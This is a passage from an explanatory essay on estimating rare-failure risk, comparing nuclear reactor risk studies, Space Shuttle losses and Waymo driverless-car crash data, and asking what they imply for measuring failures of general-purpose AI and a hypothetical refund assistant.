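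A surprising failure is different because the system may not have changed. Suppose that, after the clean year, the shop has two disclosures in one week. Under the first gamma prior, the chance of two or more in a given week was about one in 1,700. The updating formula would treat them as bad luck and raise the estimate from 1.5 disclosures a year to 3. A better explanation is that the disclosures share a cause, such as a login fault that is still active, and that the assumption of independence was wrong. The managers should stop the assistant and find the cause before they calculate anything.

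Utah's rules for pilots like Nolla's require a similar response. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription, however long the system had run without an incident.

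## How nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and driverless cars moved towards data

Nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and driverless cars all began without a record of serious failures. Each now has enough history for analysts to check some of the early estimates, which nobody can yet do for catastrophic failures of general-purpose AI.

### Reactors designed for the worst credible accident

In the 1950s and 1960s, US regulators judged reactor safety without asking how often a reactor would fail. Designers had to choose the worst accident they considered credible, usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and show that the plant could contain it.

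In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident in which the safeguards also failed would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

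"Credible" had no numerical definition, so a designer could exclude an accident without estimating its probability. The rule also directed attention to the largest pipe, although small leaks happen more often.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the probability of accidents instead of judging whether they were "credible". US commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above one melt in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, about 300 times lower.

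Rasmussen's team calculated this figure with event trees and fault trees, using data on pump and valve failures and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. To estimate the harm, they ran calculations for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
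| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The summary compared the last figure to the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US city. It said the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the melt rate could lie between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

Rasmussen's team accepted that they could not prove that their list of accidents was complete, but they had good reasons to think they had missed nothing important. They had identified every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, they knew that a large release required the fuel to melt, and they understood the physics of melting. They also refused to apply their rate to the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because those reactors would have different designs.

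### The Lewis committee's verdict

Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". The committee could not tell whether the estimated melt rate was too high or too low.

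Some of the study's errors made reactors look too dangerous, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident, while others made them look too safe, such as an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. The committee also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded, and found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not review them properly.

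Lewis and colleagues still wanted the NRC to use the method more widely. Where data were poor, they recommended using it to map the possible accidents and set bounds, without pressure to quantify the rest. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such analysis could give high confidence, as the study had tried to, that the rate of core melts was well below the limit set by experience.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979 and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a rebuttal from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, argued that the study's results were probably pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most.

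### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. But the study had not described this accident in detail. It analyzed two plants from other manufacturers and concentrated on operators who fail to act, whereas these operators turned down a working safeguard.

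The study was also roughly right about the consequences for the public. It predicted that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. This estimate left out damage to the plant, and the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion.

Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in his short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the Three Mile Island accident rescued probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

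### Learning from accidents that almost happened

The operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned about a similar near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

The NRC began analyzing such precursors systematically after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains how analysts can score one. If staff at a plant discover that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk of core damage for those months.

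Suppose an event that requires the pumps happens once in ten years, and that the plant has two pumps, each of which fails independently one time in 100. Over six months, the chance that the plant needs the pumps and both fail is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 in a million

With one pump already broken, it is

0.05 × 0.01 = 500 in a million

The plant had no accident during the six months, but one was 100 times more likely than its managers thought. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. Dozens of reactors can therefore produce useful evidence every year even if no core melts.

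The refund shop could estimate the risk from a month in which its output filter was switched off. If the assistant fetches a wrong record twice a year, as the shop guesses, the expected number of disclosures in that month would rise from 0.017 to 0.17. The nuclear analyst does the same calculation, but with counted pump failures instead of a guess.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Between the study's publication and Three Mile Island, US reactors ran for about 200 more reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time was 1% by the study's central estimate and 5% at the top of its range. The accident therefore makes the study look too optimistic, but stopping the count there exaggerates the rate of melts.

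The longer record is more consistent with the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 22%. Even half a century of operation is too little to measure the rate precisely, since the 95% interval runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 reactor-years.

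The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, about one core melt would be expected in that time, but accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five reactors. If those melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. The three at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Counting accidents instead of reactors, the chance of three or more is 8%. Chernobyl was also a different kind of reactor from those in the study. Even a crude count of all five melts gives a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the very top of the study's range.

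Even counting the melts was difficult. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's predictions with experience and concluded that they could not have underestimated the probability of a melt. Engineers did not lower a camera into the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island until 1982, and they needed several more years to establish how much had melted.

### The Space Shuttle's missing numbers

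For the Space Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on FMEA and a "critical items list" of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The list included the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets, whose failure destroyed Challenger in January 1986. The qualitative analysis had found the hazard, but the list contained hundreds of items that NASA had formally accepted, and managers could not tell from it that the seals needed attention first.

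Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they thought the loss of a Shuttle was. Working engineers said about one in 100 flights, and managers said one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it could not settle the dispute, because their probability was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, however, was 22% at the engineers' rate and one in 4,000 at the managers' rate, so the accident favoured the engineers by almost 900 to one.

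NASA could have used the record of other rockets to estimate the Shuttle's risk before the accident. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or one in 24. Allowing for early mistakes and special care, he thought a failure rate slightly below one in 100 might be achievable, but probably not one in 1,000. NASA also had evidence from near misses, because hot gas had damaged the O-rings on earlier flights. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that some damage was acceptable. Feynman replied that any damage showed something was wrong, because the designers had not intended it.

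### Ranking the tiles

Paté-Cornell uses the risk from a spacecraft's heat shield as a worked example of quantitative analysis. In 1990, she and Paul Fischbeck had studied the Shuttle's roughly 25,000 heat-resistant tiles for NASA. They divided the surface into zones and estimated four things for each:

1. How likely a tile was to come loose or be hit by debris.
2. How likely its neighbours were to follow.
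3. How likely the heat was to burn through the metal underneath.
4. How likely the damage was to disable something essential.

They estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle through tile failure at about one in 1,000 flights. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so NASA could address most of it by concentrating on those tiles. This ranking was useful even if the total was wrong, because if every estimate had been ten times too low, the same tiles would still have accounted for 85% of the risk.

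The study also identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as a source of debris. In 2003, a piece of that insulation broke a carbon panel on the front edge of Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth. The analysis had covered the tiles but not those panels. As at Three Mile Island, the analysts had identified an important cause but had not described the accident it led to.

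NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, a rate of one in 67.5. The 95% interval runs from about one in 560 to one in 19, which includes the engineers' estimate and excludes the managers'. The average also doesn't account for changes to the vehicle. A retrospective NASA analysis put the risk at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 at the end. By those estimates, the average greatly understates the risk of the first flight and overstates that of the last.

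### How many miles a driverless car needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. US drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they injured people no more often than human drivers.

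These calculations were correct, but fleets grew much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human figures.

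| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies with the kind of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, suggests that the other driver usually causes these front-to-rear crashes. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

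### Whether the comparison is fair

Teoh and his co-authors examined 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while people often do not report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this measure, Waymo had 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

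The agreement with Waymo's 82% is reassuring, but the human comparison figures differ greatly. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Comparing Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 with 1.27 would give a reduction of 47% instead of 90%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which counts injuries that the IIHS researchers would have considered too minor to report, but it shows how much the result depends on choosing the right human drivers for comparison.

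Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues consider this comparison legitimate but say that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe". They also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injuries.

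*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a US insurers' association still wants other evidence before its members price automated miles differently: data on the frequency, size and causes of losses, and on repair costs. Even the IIHS comparison is impossible for other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

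Waymo now has enough data to show fewer injuries, airbag crashes and serious injuries on ordinary streets in the areas where it has driven most. It acknowledges that it has too little data to show the same for deaths or for motorways.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but comparisons that ignore fault have to include it. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo were no safer than they are, it would still have two or fewer 6% of the time and one or none 2% of the time, so whether the data show that Waymo is safer could depend on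 a single crash.

Waymo has also tried to learn about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that people cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

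In a new city, the record has to build up again. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three places, but the evidence behind the three figures is very unequal:

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

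Early figures can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but this was based on two crashes. Waymo now has data from many more miles and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

Software updates are harder to assess because Waymo combines the miles from all versions. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, based on the total of 220 million that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. If an update in April had made serious crashes five times as frequent, the expected number in those three months would have risen from about 0.6 to 2.8, but the overall reduction would still have been about 91%. Waymo uses a safety case rather than this record to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

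A dangerous behaviour may also never appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The company recalled its software and said it had updated every affected car by November 17, 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Because the fleet drives much more than it used to, the number of incidents could have risen even if each mile had become safer. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these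 incidents did not affect its crash rate.

### How far these examples apply to general-purpose AI

The nuclear record supports building a probabilistic model early to find out which hazards need attention, but gives less support to publishing the total risk as if it were a measurement. Reactor analysts also had advantages that AI developers lack. They had failure data for pumps and valves, and they could work backwards from melted fuel, because a large radioactive release was impossible without it. A general-purpose model can cause harm through bad medical advice, a cyberattack or a stolen database, and no single event has to precede all three. The refund shop is closer to the nuclear case, since every disclosure has to start from its stored customer data.

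The Shuttle's history supports asking engineers for numbers and borrowing failure rates from similar machines, even when the range of estimates is wide. Estimates of one in 50 and one in 100 were both far more accurate than one in 100,000. But rockets resemble one another more closely than a new AI model resembles earlier software. The loss of a Shuttle is also obvious, whereas an AI system can disclose a record without anyone noticing.

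Driverless cars show that developers can measure common harms while still relying on simulation and safety cases for rare ones. Waymo could measure common harms because a mile is a reasonable unit of use and human drivers provide a baseline. For the refund assistant, the baseline could be the mistakes of human clerks. A general-purpose model has no comparable unit or baseline, because one conversation may be about a recipe and the next may give the model control of a company's servers. Some users also keep looking for ways to make a chatbot misbehave, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a Waymo crash.

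AI developers can gather data faster than Waymo, which needed years to drive 271 million miles. The largest chatbots answer more than 271 million questions in a day. That is enough for their developers to calculate a rate for common failures, provided that they can recognise the failures and agree on which conversations to count.
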